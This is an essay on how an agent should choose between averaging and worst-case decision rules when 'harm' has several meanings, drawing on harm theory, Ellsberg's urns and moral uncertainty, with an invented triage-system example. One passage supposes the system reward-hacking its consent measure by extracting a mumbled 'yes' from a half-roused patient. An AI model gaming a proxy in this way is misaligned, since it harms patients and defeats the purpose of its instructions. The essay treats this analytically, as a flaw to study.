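# Average or worst case: choosing a decision rule when "harm" has several possible meanings

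## What is the choice when "harm" has several meanings?

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options. In most of decision theory, the agent already knows what it wants to bring about or avoid, and is unsure only which option will do it. An agent instructed to avoid harm may also be unsure what harm is. Philosophers, courts and computer scientists have proposed several accounts, more than one of which is defensible, and these sometimes rank the same options differently. So the agent may know exactly what each option would do and still not know which one does the least harm.

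An agent that is unsure which account of harm is right can weight each account by how likely it is to be right, and choose the option that does the least harm on average. Or it can judge each option by the account on which it does the most harm, and choose the option for which that harm is smallest. The two rules agree in easy cases. When they disagree, the choice between them depends largely on how easily someone can exploit an agent that follows the rule, and on how much of the agent's behaviour depends on arbitrary choices by whoever set it up.

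The philosopher Ben Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved notions. But an agent that has to obey a text that uses the word still needs to interpret it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Bradley and contrasts his view with the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, which used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

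From here on, an interpretation of harm is a possible account of what counts as harm that is precise enough to give every option a harm score. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that an interpretation is the right one.

### Three interpretations

On the worse-off interpretation, an action harms someone if it leaves her worse off than some baseline, usually the way things would have gone without the action. Accounts of this shape dominate the field. (Adam Wingårdh, whose new objection to them appears in summary in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), starts from that fact.) Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the idea into a formula. Choose a default action. Use a causal model to work out how this same patient would have fared under the default. Then take

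harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

where U, the utility, is a number for how good an outcome is for her. Cases where the action did better than the default count as zero, so benefits to some patients can't cancel harms to others.

The motivating case is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either treatment, so outcome statistics can't distinguish them. But half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with 0 for treatment 1. This difference explains why doctors prefer treatment 1.

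The standard counterexample is preemption. In Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015), Jim breaks a man's arm, and if he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The victim is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, but it seems absurd to deny that his broken arm is a harm. Richens and colleagues reply that one should sometimes count only the effects that run along certain causal paths, which here means ignoring how Jim's act affected what Joe did. That works, but somebody has to choose the paths, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a thief who takes one dollar and thereby stops a second thief from taking two, and a bystander who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two stories have the same causal model. Most people see harm in the first and not in the second, and the formalism gives both verdicts only if the modeller asks a different question each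 time. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets modellers tailor the result.

The baseline is also a choice. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it would be odd to call him a victim. Now suppose Batman doesn't tip a waiter. Beckers and colleagues observe that the causal structure is the same, but that Americans will tend to see this as harm and Europeans won't, because the two groups have different default expectations.

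Under the bad-state interpretation, as Gardner (2014) defines it, an action harms someone if it causes her to be in a state that is bad regardless of how it compares with other states she could have been in. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman lists pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death as bad states. The cases that motivate this interpretation involve people who were never better off and never could have been. In *Can we harm and benefit in creating?*, Harman (2004) considers a policy of permitting radioactive waste that also changes which people come into existence. Those who later fall ill can't complain that the policy left them worse off, since they wouldn't exist without it, yet it seems to have harmed them.

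Against this stand people who lose a great deal and remain comfortable. A thief who takes half of someone's lottery jackpot has presumably harmed the winner, though half a jackpot is a fine thing to have. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, uses a very intelligent professor who takes a drug and loses a few points of IQ. The account also errs in the other direction. Rabenberg imagines a wizard who replaces a torn-off arm with a mediocre one that hurts when its owner raises it. The wizard has caused a painful condition, and has plainly done the patient a favour. (Any surgeon is in roughly the wizard's position.)

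Some definitions combine the two. On Unruh's, someone suffers harm if she is badly off or if her well-being is lower than it was before. Beckers and colleagues instead require that the outcome fall below a default level of utility, and also that the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They borrow a notion of causation that holds fixed what actually happened, so their definition handles preemption. For example, a heart attack harms Batman even if a cannonball would have killed him a millisecond later. These are serious proposals about when harm occurs, but a yes-or-no test doesn't rank three options that all do some harm, and the default level still has to be chosen. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about that level, and they consider this flexibility an advantage.

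The consent interpretation is the least orthodox as an account of *harm*. It holds that doing something to a person's body without her agreement harms her, however well things turn out. *Informed Consent* (Archard 2008) gives a pure case, in which someone takes a painless swab from the open mouth of a sleeping woman. Archard expects most people to judge that the swab-taker has wronged her. A legal counterpart is *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). Georgette Malette arrived at a hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash, carrying a signed card that refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. Dr. Shulman transfused her anyway. The trial judge found no negligence and thought the treatment might well have saved Malette's life, but still awarded her $20,000 for battery, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

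Archard thinks the swab is a trespass, which is wrong whether or not it causes harm. If he is right, consent belongs outside the part of the agent's instructions that covers harm. Seana Shiffrin comes closer to counting the swab as a harm, because she takes a harm to be a state that clashes badly with a person's will. Rabenberg objects that a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud produces such a clash without harming the child.

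For a medical agent the more pressing counterexample is the ordinary emergency patient, who has left no instructions and would obviously have said yes. The Ontario court acknowledged an exception for such patients when treatment is urgent and a reasonable person would agree to it, but it is unclear whether that exception rests on anything like consent. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) raises two worries. Consent has its effect only when someone actually gives it. And if the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, then her wanting to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can serve one value behind autonomy, not living at odds with one's deepest commitments, but cannot serve the other, deciding for oneself. Someone who cares mainly about deciding for oneself could therefore still consider it a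 grave matter to treat a patient who has left no instructions.

### The triage example

A triage system has to decide how to treat an unconscious patient, and it has found no card or relative to indicate her wishes. It can give full treatment now (option A), wait until staff can ask her (option B), or give partial treatment now and leave the rest until she wakes (option C). The table shows how much harm each option does under each interpretation of "harm", from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst). Each column heading includes the system's credence in that interpretation.

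| Option | Worse-off (0.6) | Bad-state (0.3) | Consent (0.1) | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full treatment now | 0 | 20 | 90 | 15 | 90 |
| B: wait and ask | 30 | 30 | 0 | 27 | 30 |
| C: partial treatment now | 10 | 45 | 25 | 22 | 45 |

These scores and credences are invented. The table also assumes a common scale, on which 30 points of one kind of harm are exactly as bad as 30 points of another, and nobody has shown that such a scale exists.

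The baseline in the worse-off column is prompt standard care, so waiting leaves the patient worse off than she could expect to be, and A scores 0. A's score follows from the choice of baseline, because on the definition of Richens and colleagues, an agent that performs the default action never does harm. Beckers and colleagues press this point with the example of a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who turns out to have a terrible allergy to it. In the bad-state column, A leaves her sore from the treatment, B leaves her in pain while she waits, and C scores worst because half-finished treatment means a long painful interval and a second procedure. The consent column counts only actual agreement as consent. This is stricter than the law in many emergencies, but the legal exception requires that delay threaten death or serious injury, and a wait that scores only 30 may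 not qualify.

The averaging rule is to choose the option with the lowest credence-weighted mean harm. That mean is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 15 for A, 18 + 9 + 0 = 27 for B, and 6 + 13.5 + 2.5 = 22 for C. A has the lowest mean, so following the rule means treating her.

The worst-case rule is to choose the option whose highest harm score is lowest. The highest scores are 90, 30 and 45, so the choice is B, which is to wait. Decision theorists call the rule minimax when the numbers are losses, as here, and maximin when they are gains.

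The averaging rule ranks the options A, C, B, and the worst-case rule ranks them in the reverse order, B, C, A. Neither picks C, but some intermediate rules, such as minimax regret, can favour middling options like it.

### What the agent is unsure about

The triage system's uncertainty may be about what will happen, such as whether the patient wakes within the hour or whether partial treatment will hold. It may also be about what counts as harm. Later observation of the patient will resolve the first kind of uncertainty, but it won't show whether the bad-state interpretation of harm was correct. Two people can agree on every fact about a doctor who ended the life of a patient in great pain and still disagree about whether the doctor harmed the patient. Beckers and colleagues trace that disagreement to different defaults.

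Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes the same point with a triage system that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Perfect predictions of every medical outcome would still leave open which choice minimises harm. (Young's dilemma sets the worst-off patient against the total. The worst case in the worst-case rule, as the term applies here, ranges over interpretations, and there is only one patient.)

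Young also argues that no specification can capture harm completely, because the truth about harm lies outside the specification. The proof sketch relies on the premise that anything external to a system must contain information the system lacks. That premise seems too strong, since a photocopy is external to the original but may contain no information the original lacks. But the problem arises even on the weaker claim that several meanings remain possible after a lot of careful specification.

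Known odds, such as the 20% death rate of treatment 2, also differ from ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, where the agent can't assign one precise probability. Many people treat the two quite differently, as Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem illustrates. Uncertainty about events can be of either kind. A well-studied drug has known odds, but an untried one may not.

It's less clear that the odds on a meaning could ever be known. The averaging rule treats the figures 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as odds, but they don't come from repeated trials, as the odds of drawing a ball from an urn can. Young represents "harm" as a probability distribution over meanings, which reflects how different people and cultures weight them. A survey could estimate that distribution, but it would measure the share of people who use the word in a given way, not the probability that they are right. Young measures the ambiguity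 by the entropy of the distribution, which is about 1.3 bits for the triage credences. The entropy would be the same even if all three interpretations ranked the options identically and the choice between them made no difference to the decision.

### Exploitation and arbitrariness

"Exploitation" covers three different dangers. One is a sure loss, in which a trader offers the agent bets or exchanges, the agent accepts each on its merits, and together they leave it worse off whatever happens.

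An opponent who can predict the agent doesn't need to trade with it to exploit it. He can work out what the agent's rule will make it do and arrange the situation so that this action has bad results. For example, someone who wants a worst-case triage system to withhold treatment only has to get one interpretation onto its list under which treatment counts as very harmful. The interpretation needn't be plausible, because the rule ignores credences.

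The last danger, which requires no adversary, is that an agent searching through many options will tend to find those that its harm measure scores too low. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well on a proxy measure while doing badly on what it was meant to capture. If the consent measure checks only whether the patient said yes, the system could find option D, which is to rouse her just enough to get a mumbled "yes" and give full treatment. D scores 0, 20 and 0, for a mean of 6 and a maximum of 20, so both rules choose it.

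Arbitrariness can enter through the list of candidate interpretations, their weights or their scale. For example, the list could include a different version of "worse off than a baseline" for each possible baseline. If the baseline is no treatment instead of prompt care, and partial treatment is at least no worse than nothing, every score in the worse-off column becomes 0. The means are then 15 for A, 9 for B and 16 for C, so the averaging rule switches to B (waiting). The worst-case rule still picks B. If the consent interpretation is removed from the original list instead, the maxima become 20 for A, 30 for B and 45 for C, and the worst-case rule switches to A.

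Only the averaging rule depends on the weights, and its choice is sensitive to them. If the credence in the consent interpretation rises from 0.1 while the other two credences stay in a ratio of two to one, the rule picks A until that credence reaches 0.1875, then C until it reaches 0.25, then B. It would take unusual confidence to say that one's credence in a contested theory of harm is 0.15 rather than 0.2, yet that difference changes the choice from A to C.

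A deeper worry is that credences about which baseline is right may not be about anything. Alastair Norcross denies that there is any fundamental moral fact of the form "act A harms person X"; there are only facts about how the results of an act compare with those of some alternative. If he is right, no baseline is the right one. *Some Acts Really Harm* begins its reply by arguing that people trying not to harm each other, and courts deciding on compensation, need a definite answer about whether an act harms someone. That need is a good reason to want an answer, but not obviously a reason to think there is one.

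Multiplying a single column of the table by a constant can change what either rule picks. Beckers and colleagues normalise utilities so that the best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which they describe as a simplification. Normalising this way gives every interpretation the same range, but it doesn't make the worst violation of consent as bad as the worst injury. Richens and colleagues face a version of this problem even with only one interpretation, because their agent trades harm against benefit at a rate λ that someone must choose. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, the best dose is 19.3 mg a day when λ is 0 and 17.3 mg when λ is 100. They think a large λ suits medicine, where doctors expect benefits to exceed harms by a wide margin, but the trial data don't determine its value.

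## Why do people avoid unknown odds, and are they right to?

The averaging rule needs a definite credence in each interpretation of harm. But when people face odds they don't know, many of them choose in a way that no definite credences can explain. The standard demonstrations come from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. (Daniel Ellsberg was a decision theorist and military analyst at the RAND Corporation, and became famous ten years later for leaking the Pentagon Papers.)

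### Two problems with urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, each red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other could be anything. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn has that colour, and nothing otherwise. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the urn with the known mix, both for a bet on red and for a bet on black.

Suppose such a person has a single probability p for drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn when betting on red means p is less than 1/2. Preferring it when betting on black means 1 − p is less than 1/2, so p is more than 1/2, which contradicts the first preference. Risk aversion doesn't explain these preferences, because every bet has the same two prizes and only the chance of winning differs.

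Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, restates the problem in terms of prices. If someone values money linearly and assigns a single probability to red, her prices for the red bet and the black bet on the same urn must add up to $100. People typically price the two colours equally but pay less for bets on the unknown urn. If they pay $40 for each, the prices add up to only $80. A range of probabilities can explain this. If the chance of red can be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and each bet is valued at its lowest chance of winning, red is worth $40. Black is also worth $40, because its chance is only 40% when red's is 60%. This range is a simple example of a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief too imprecise for a single distribution. Maxmin expected utility ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set.

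The other problem uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The most common pattern is to prefer betting on "red" to "black", and on "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If r, b and y are a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r and contradicts the first requirement.

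This pattern breaks the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived the averaging approach in 1954. He showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if they assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected utility. Under the sure-thing principle, if two options pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that amount shouldn't affect which option a person prefers. In the table, "red" and "black" both pay $0 on yellow. Raising that to $100 turns them into "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so the preference shouldn't flip.

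Adding a $100 prize for yellow removes the ambiguity from the bet on black, which goes from anywhere between 0 and 60 winning balls to exactly 60, but it introduces ambiguity into the bet on red, which goes from exactly 30 winning balls to anywhere between 30 and 90.

People who make the usual choices must be cautious about the odds, not just about which colour is drawn. Every bet in the table could pay $0 or $100, so someone who looks only at the worst colour is indifferent between them all. Ellsberg proposed scoring each bet by a weighted average of the best estimate of the chance of winning, with weight ρ, and the lowest chance the urn allows, with weight 1 − ρ. If the best estimate is 30 balls of each colour, "red" scores 1/3, "black" ρ/3, "red or yellow" (1 + ρ)/3 and "black or yellow" 2/3. Any ρ below 1 gives the usual choices. Ellsberg wrote that people who choose this way don't actually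 expect the worst, but act as though it were somewhat more likely than they estimate.

The proof assumes that she cares only about the prize. Someone might also value having a decent chance of winning, and value each extra bit of chance less than the one before. If a chance c is worth √c to her, a known even chance is worth about 0.71, while an urn that is equally likely to be all red or all black is worth either 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. Her preference still follows an average, but of the value she places on her chance of winning rather than the value of the money.

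### How common and how strong is it?

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put hypothetical bets to economists and statisticians, many of them at seminars, and gave them time to reconsider, because he wanted people who understood the axioms and still chose to break them. Savage himself was among them when Ellsberg tested him in 1958. The majority preferred options with known odds to otherwise similar options with unknown odds, an attitude now called ambiguity aversion. A minority preferred the unknown odds, which breaks the same axiom, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

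Laboratory experiments with real money have mostly confirmed the majority pattern in Ellsberg's original set-up, but its cause is less clear. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, gave 142 subjects bets on four urns of ten balls each. One urn held five red and five black, and one had an unknown mix. For the third, the experimenter drew a ticket numbered 0 to 10 and put in that many red balls. The last held ten red or ten black, with equal probability. Subjects picked a colour for each urn and named the lowest price they would accept for the bet. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars for 104 of them and 20 for the other 38.

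Apart from the urn with the unknown mix, every urn gives exactly an even chance of winning. Two of them just get there in two stages, and someone who multiplies the probabilities correctly should price them like the five-and-five urn. Only 23 subjects did so, and 22 of these also gave the unknown urn the same price as the five-and-five urn. Of the 119 who didn't, 113 priced the unknown urn differently. (Some of these priced it higher, so the figure isn't a count of ambiguity-averse people.)

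This association counts against reading ambiguity aversion as a considered response to missing information, because no information is missing from the two-stage urns. It also counts against maxmin expected utility as a description of people, since the theory allows for a dislike of unknown odds but assumes that people handle known odds correctly. At most one of the 114 subjects who weren't neutral about ambiguity fits it. However, Halevy counts only identical prices as a pass, so a subject whose prices are slightly noisy will tend to fail both tests, and that alone would produce some association.

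Other experiments have found a looser link. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, report that most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects got the two-stage risks wrong. Almost a quarter of the subjects who got them right weren't neutral about ambiguity, and all of these were among the more quantitatively sophisticated subjects. So at least some people who can do the arithmetic treat unknown odds differently from known ones. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, found that attitudes to ambiguity are much more closely related to attitudes to two-stage uncertainty when the second layer is subjective than when its probabilities are given.

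It's also unclear how strong the aversion is. In Ellsberg's example, 30 of the 90 balls are red, so someone who thinks black and yellow are equally likely would be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black if ambiguity didn't bother her. Because even the slightest dislike of ambiguity tips her choice, the example is good for detecting the aversion but badly suited to measuring it.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, dealt with this by varying the proportion of red. They used cards instead of balls, and white instead of yellow. They used a series of choices to find the proportion of red at which a subject was indifferent between "red" and "black", and the proportion at which she was indifferent between "red or white" and "black or white". The sure-thing principle requires the two proportions to be equal. If she follows it and thinks black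 and white equally likely, both are 1/3. Ambiguity aversion lowers the first proportion and raises the second. At the extreme, someone who assumes the worst possible mix would bet on red over black even if only one card in a hundred were red, because the deck might contain no black cards.

Binmore and colleagues expected to find substantial ambiguity aversion, but it was only a secondary effect. Treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted behaviour much better than any rival theory they tested. This is compatible with the majority pattern in the original problem if many people have a mild preference for known odds that matters mainly when options are nearly tied. The result is evidence against the idea that people in general follow anything like a pure worst-case rule.

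In the earlier studies that Binmore and colleagues review, the effect is also stronger when the known chance of winning is moderate or high, and when subjects see the known and unknown bets side by side. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) surveys the experimental work and finds mixed results on what strengthens or weakens attitudes to unknown odds, on the psychology behind them, and on whether they predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

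Ambiguity aversion is common when people stand to gain, but some studies find that most people prefer the ambiguous option when they stand to lose. Harm is a loss, so the way people choose may be evidence against a cautious rule for an agent that has to avoid harm.

### Is it a mistake?

None of this shows whether ambiguity aversion is rational, because we can't judge whether a habit is sensible by how common it is.

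In a comment published alongside Ellsberg's article, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa made what still seems the neatest argument that avoiding unknown odds is an error. He compared two packages of bets, each settled by tossing a fair coin. In the first, heads gives you the bet on "red" and tails the bet on "black or yellow". In the second, heads gives you "black" and tails "red or yellow". Someone with the usual preferences likes the first package better whichever way the coin lands, so it seems she should prefer it. But whichever ball is drawn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give an even chance and she has no reason to prefer either. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the original problem, or else that the preference Raiffa thought compelling in the new problem isn't. The first answer has some merit, since the coin removes the ambiguity she was reacting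 to. But in the two-urn problem, she can get a known even chance from the unknown urn by tossing a coin herself to decide which colour to bet on.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They say the theories that do so lead to conduct most economists would call absurd, such as caring about irrelevant sunk costs or turning down free information. They also object that the "beliefs" in these theories aren't beliefs as economists understand them, because the theories have no useful account of how to update them. Their simpler explanation is that people learn to be wary of odds that others can manipulate, since in ordinary life the person offering a bet on an unknown urn may have filled it. People then carry this habit into laboratories, where nobody is manipulating the odds.

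Halevy's subjects chose their own colours, so an experimenter couldn't profit by stacking the urn against a particular colour. Most of them still gave the unknown urn a different price. Either a misapplied habit of guarding against manipulated odds or a settled dislike of ambiguity would produce this result, so the experiment doesn't decide between them. The habit is appropriate where somebody can manipulate the odds.

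The 90-ball urn illustrates the complaint about free information. Suppose a woman ranks bets by their lowest chance of winning. She wins if the ball is yellow, and she must also name red or black as a second winning colour. She names black, because "black or yellow" covers 60 balls for certain while "red or yellow" might cover only 30. Now suppose she can learn whether the ball is yellow before she names a colour. If it isn't, the chance that it's red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it's black is between 0 and 2/3. Red has the higher lowest chance, so she names red. But planning to name red after that news amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which she rejected at the start, so if she foresees this she will refuse to be told whether the ball is yellow.

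In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts that this happens but denies that it's absurd. The woman would not object to the information if she could bind herself to name black. She is protecting her commitment to the plan, and information as such still has positive value for her. More generally, the sure-thing principle, together with Savage's rule for updating, is equivalent to consequentialism plus dynamic consistency. Consequentialism means that payoffs no longer available and events that didn't happen don't affect a later choice. Dynamic consistency means still wanting, after new information, to carry out the plan that was best beforehand. Anyone with Ellsberg preferences has to weaken at least one of these, and the odd behaviour follows from whichever one they weaken. On this view, the behaviour is a known drawback of those preferences, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein are only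 reporting their own distaste for it.

This is a good defence of a person who has thought about her preferences and is happy with them. Siniscalchi doesn't extend it to agents who fail to foresee their own changes of mind, since they can end up with options that are worse whatever happens. The defence is less helpful to someone deciding how an agent should choose. The designers of a triage system give it its preferences, so they can't ask whether it is comfortable with them. They have to decide whether a system that sometimes refuses a free test result is acceptable, and in a hospital that seems a serious drawback.

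Other replies concede more. Klaus Nehring partly agrees with the critics and proposes that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, not at avoiding ambiguity for its own sake. A robust choice depends on which other options are available, so it can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. Insisting on those conditions anyway leads to ambiguity aversion, which Nehring calls only "semi-rational". Mukerji, in *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, answers that many of the criticisms don't apply to newer models, and that Ellsberg's urns are a poor illustration of why ambiguity-sensitive choice is appealing.

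### From urns to harm

An Ellsberg-like preference is easy to construct for harm. Suppose there are only two interpretations of harm. Treating the patient has a harm score of 0 on the first and 60 on the second, waiting scores 60 and 0, and a third option scores 35 on both. If the credence in the first interpretation is p, the mean harm is 60(1 − p) for treating and 60p for waiting. The smaller of these is never above 30, so the averaging rule never picks the third option. The worst-case rule picks it because its worst score is 35, while the other two options each have a worst score of 60. A doctor might well agree, because it's the only option that avoids severe harm on every reasonable interpretation. Her preference looks coherent, but no average of these scores represents it.

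Raiffa's coin also works here. Tossing it to decide between treating and waiting gives an expected harm of 30 under both interpretations, which is less than 35. It is less obvious whether this should change the doctor's decision, because once the coin has landed, the patient gets one option or the other, and the harm is still 60 under one of the two interpretations.

Ellsberg's chooser knows the limits of her ignorance, because she has been told that between 0 and 60 of the urn's balls are black. The triage system has no similar limits, from the word "harm", on how far its credence in the consent interpretation could reasonably range. Suppose it judges each option by its highest mean harm over that range, and keeps the other two credences in a ratio of two to one. With a range of 0.05 to 0.15, the highest means are about 19 for full treatment, 28.5 for waiting and 22 for partial treatment,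 so the system treats the patient fully. If the range extends to 0.2, the figure for full treatment rises to about 23 while partial treatment stays near 22, so the system switches to partial treatment. If it allows every combination of credences, each option's highest mean is its score on its worst interpretation, and the system waits.

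## What does averaging over interpretations assume?

Philosophers have studied the averaging rule mainly as a way of choosing between whole moral theories, and they call it maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. If an agent has credences p₁ to pₙ in n theories, and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a under theory i, the agent should choose the option with the highest

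EC(a) = p₁CW₁(a) + p₂CW₂(a) + … + pₙCWₙ(a).

For the triage system, the theories are interpretations of harm, and choiceworthiness is the negative of the harm score. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the rule for cases where choiceworthiness can be measured in amounts that are comparable across theories. Their theories usually cover everything that counts for or against an option, whereas an interpretation of harm covers only the harm. But MacAskill and Ord also allow partial theories, so the rule carries over as long as harm is the only thing the system has to weigh.

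### The parallel with uncertainty about facts

MacAskill and Ord's main argument is that people use the same decision rule whether they are unsure about biology, history or arithmetic, so a special rule for morality would be arbitrary. They imagine Sophie, who is certain that it's wrong to eat a person but doesn't know whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If these doubts called for different rules, it might be worth it for her to spend a lot finding out which one she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

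This seems right, but it doesn't by itself favour averaging. MacAskill and Ord say that if some risk-averse rule is correct for uncertainty about facts, it is also correct for moral uncertainty. The same presumably holds for ambiguity-averse rules. If Ellsberg's subjects were reasonable to prefer the urn with the known mix, the parallel supports using maxmin expected utility for interpretations of harm, whose odds are even less well known.

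Their examples also support averaging less than they seem to. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would bring the woman to a welfare of 50 or the chimpanzee to 100, and half each would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. The expected values are 50 for giving the woman everything, 50 for giving the chimpanzee everything, and 73.5 for splitting the dose. Splitting does look like the right choice, and that refutes the rule of simply following the theory one finds most likely. But a rule that minimises the largest possible regret (how far an option falls short of the best one available under the same theory) would also split the dose. Splitting falls short by at most 2 points, while either alternative might fall short by 50. So the example supports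 hedging, but it doesn't show that averaging is the right way to hedge.

### The aggregation theorem

A more ambitious argument starts from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group of people. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories. Suppose the options include lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem assumes that

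- each theory's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which amounts to ranking them by the expected value of some score uᵢ;
- the agent's own ranking satisfies the same axioms, with a score U;
- whenever every theory ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the agent.

It follows that U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ, where none of the weights c₁ to cₙ is negative. So a rational agent that respects unanimity has to rank its options by a weighted sum.

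An agent that follows the worst-case rule must therefore break one of the assumptions, and which one depends on how it scores a coin toss. In the earlier example, treating and waiting each had a worst score of 60, and tossing a coin between them had an expected harm of 30 under each interpretation. Suppose a third option scores 35 under both. If the agent scores the toss at 30, it violates the axioms, because a lottery between two equally bad options should be exactly as bad as either of them. If it instead takes the worst case for each side of the coin, it scores the toss at 60 and prefers the third option. That goes against a unanimous ranking, because the toss has the lower expected harm under both interpretations.

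It is debatable how much this should trouble a defender of the worst-case rule. The first version concerns the independence axiom, which is closely related to Savage's sure-thing principle. Anyone who finds Ellsberg's choices reasonable has already rejected something very like independence. The second version is harder to defend, because it means doing something that is worse in expectation on every interpretation the agent takes seriously.

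The theorem is also a weak argument for this particular average, since the weights needn't be the agent's credences. Hänni and Popper point out that an agent can give its favourite theory a weight of 1 and all the others 0 and still satisfy every assumption. In the triage example, weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give totals of 40 for full treatment, 18 for waiting and 23 for partial treatment, so a system that waits can satisfy the assumptions too. The theorem does rule out changing the weights from one decision to the next, but the averaging rule also requires meaningful credences and scores on a common scale.

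### Can an agent have credences about what "harm" means?

One reason to doubt that interpretations of harm can have probabilities is that the correct one, if there is one, is presumably correct necessarily. No chance process could have made the bad-state interpretation right. MacAskill and Ord answer with an example from mathematics. Whether the 1000th digit of π is a 7 isn't a matter of chance either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is.

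That resolves the worry about necessity, but in the example, unlike the triage case, a calculation would settle the bet and the figure of 0.1 is based on how often each digit turns up. In *Maximising expected value under axiological uncertainty*, Riedener (2015) accepts that a probability distribution over theories of value needs an account of what it means, and tries to provide one.

Averaging also assumes that the question has an answer to be uncertain about, and on some views it doesn't. If moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts, it's unclear what a credence in one would be. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, set this dispute aside by assuming that moral claims can be true. The word "harm" might also be indeterminate between the candidate interpretations. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic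 Comparisons* compares indeterminate value to the latitude of Chile, which is a range, 17° to 56° South. It would be a mistake to assign probabilities to the latitudes within that range. If harm is indeterminate in this way, a credence of 0.6 in one interpretation is the same kind of mistake.

Credences are easiest to make sense of when they are about what the people who wrote the instruction meant. That is an ordinary factual question, and the rest of the text, earlier drafts and the writers' other decisions are evidence about it. Answering it doesn't establish what harm really is, but that may not matter much for a system whose job is to follow the instruction. This approach works less well if the writers never thought about unconscious patients, and they may well not have.

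MacAskill and Ord say that their argument doesn't depend on the exact credences, and that a version of their view would work with imprecise ones. That's fair for a general defence of averaging, but it helps less with the triage system, because the system's choice is so sensitive to the exact credences.

### Objections to hedging

Some philosophers think an agent shouldn't take its moral uncertainty into account at all. Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, accepts that what a person ought to do can depend on her beliefs about the facts. If she reasonably mistakes rat poison for painkillers, then in one sense she ought to give it to a friend with a headache. We need this sense of "ought" because people often can't learn the facts, need advice they can use, and are usually excused for not knowing the facts.

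Hedden doubts that these reasons extend to ignorance about morality. Basic moral truths may be knowable by reflection alone, and so in principle by everyone. A good person cares about her friends and about fairness, and there is something fetishistic about wanting to minimise one's expected wrongness for its own sake. Moral ignorance may also be no excuse. Hedden borrows an example from Elizabeth Harman, who assumes that abortion is permissible and argues that people who shout at women outside clinics are to blame even if they formed their beliefs responsibly.

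The digits of π are also knowable by reflection alone, but that doesn't tell anyone how to bet on a digit before calculating it. Hedden admits that someone who has to act now may need to decide first and put off further thought. A triage system handling an unconscious patient is always in that position, so its designers have to give it some rule. Blame is irrelevant to which rule they should install, and the charge of fetishism has little force against them. They can make the system give weight to consent because they care about patients' control over their own bodies, without caring about wrongness in the abstract.

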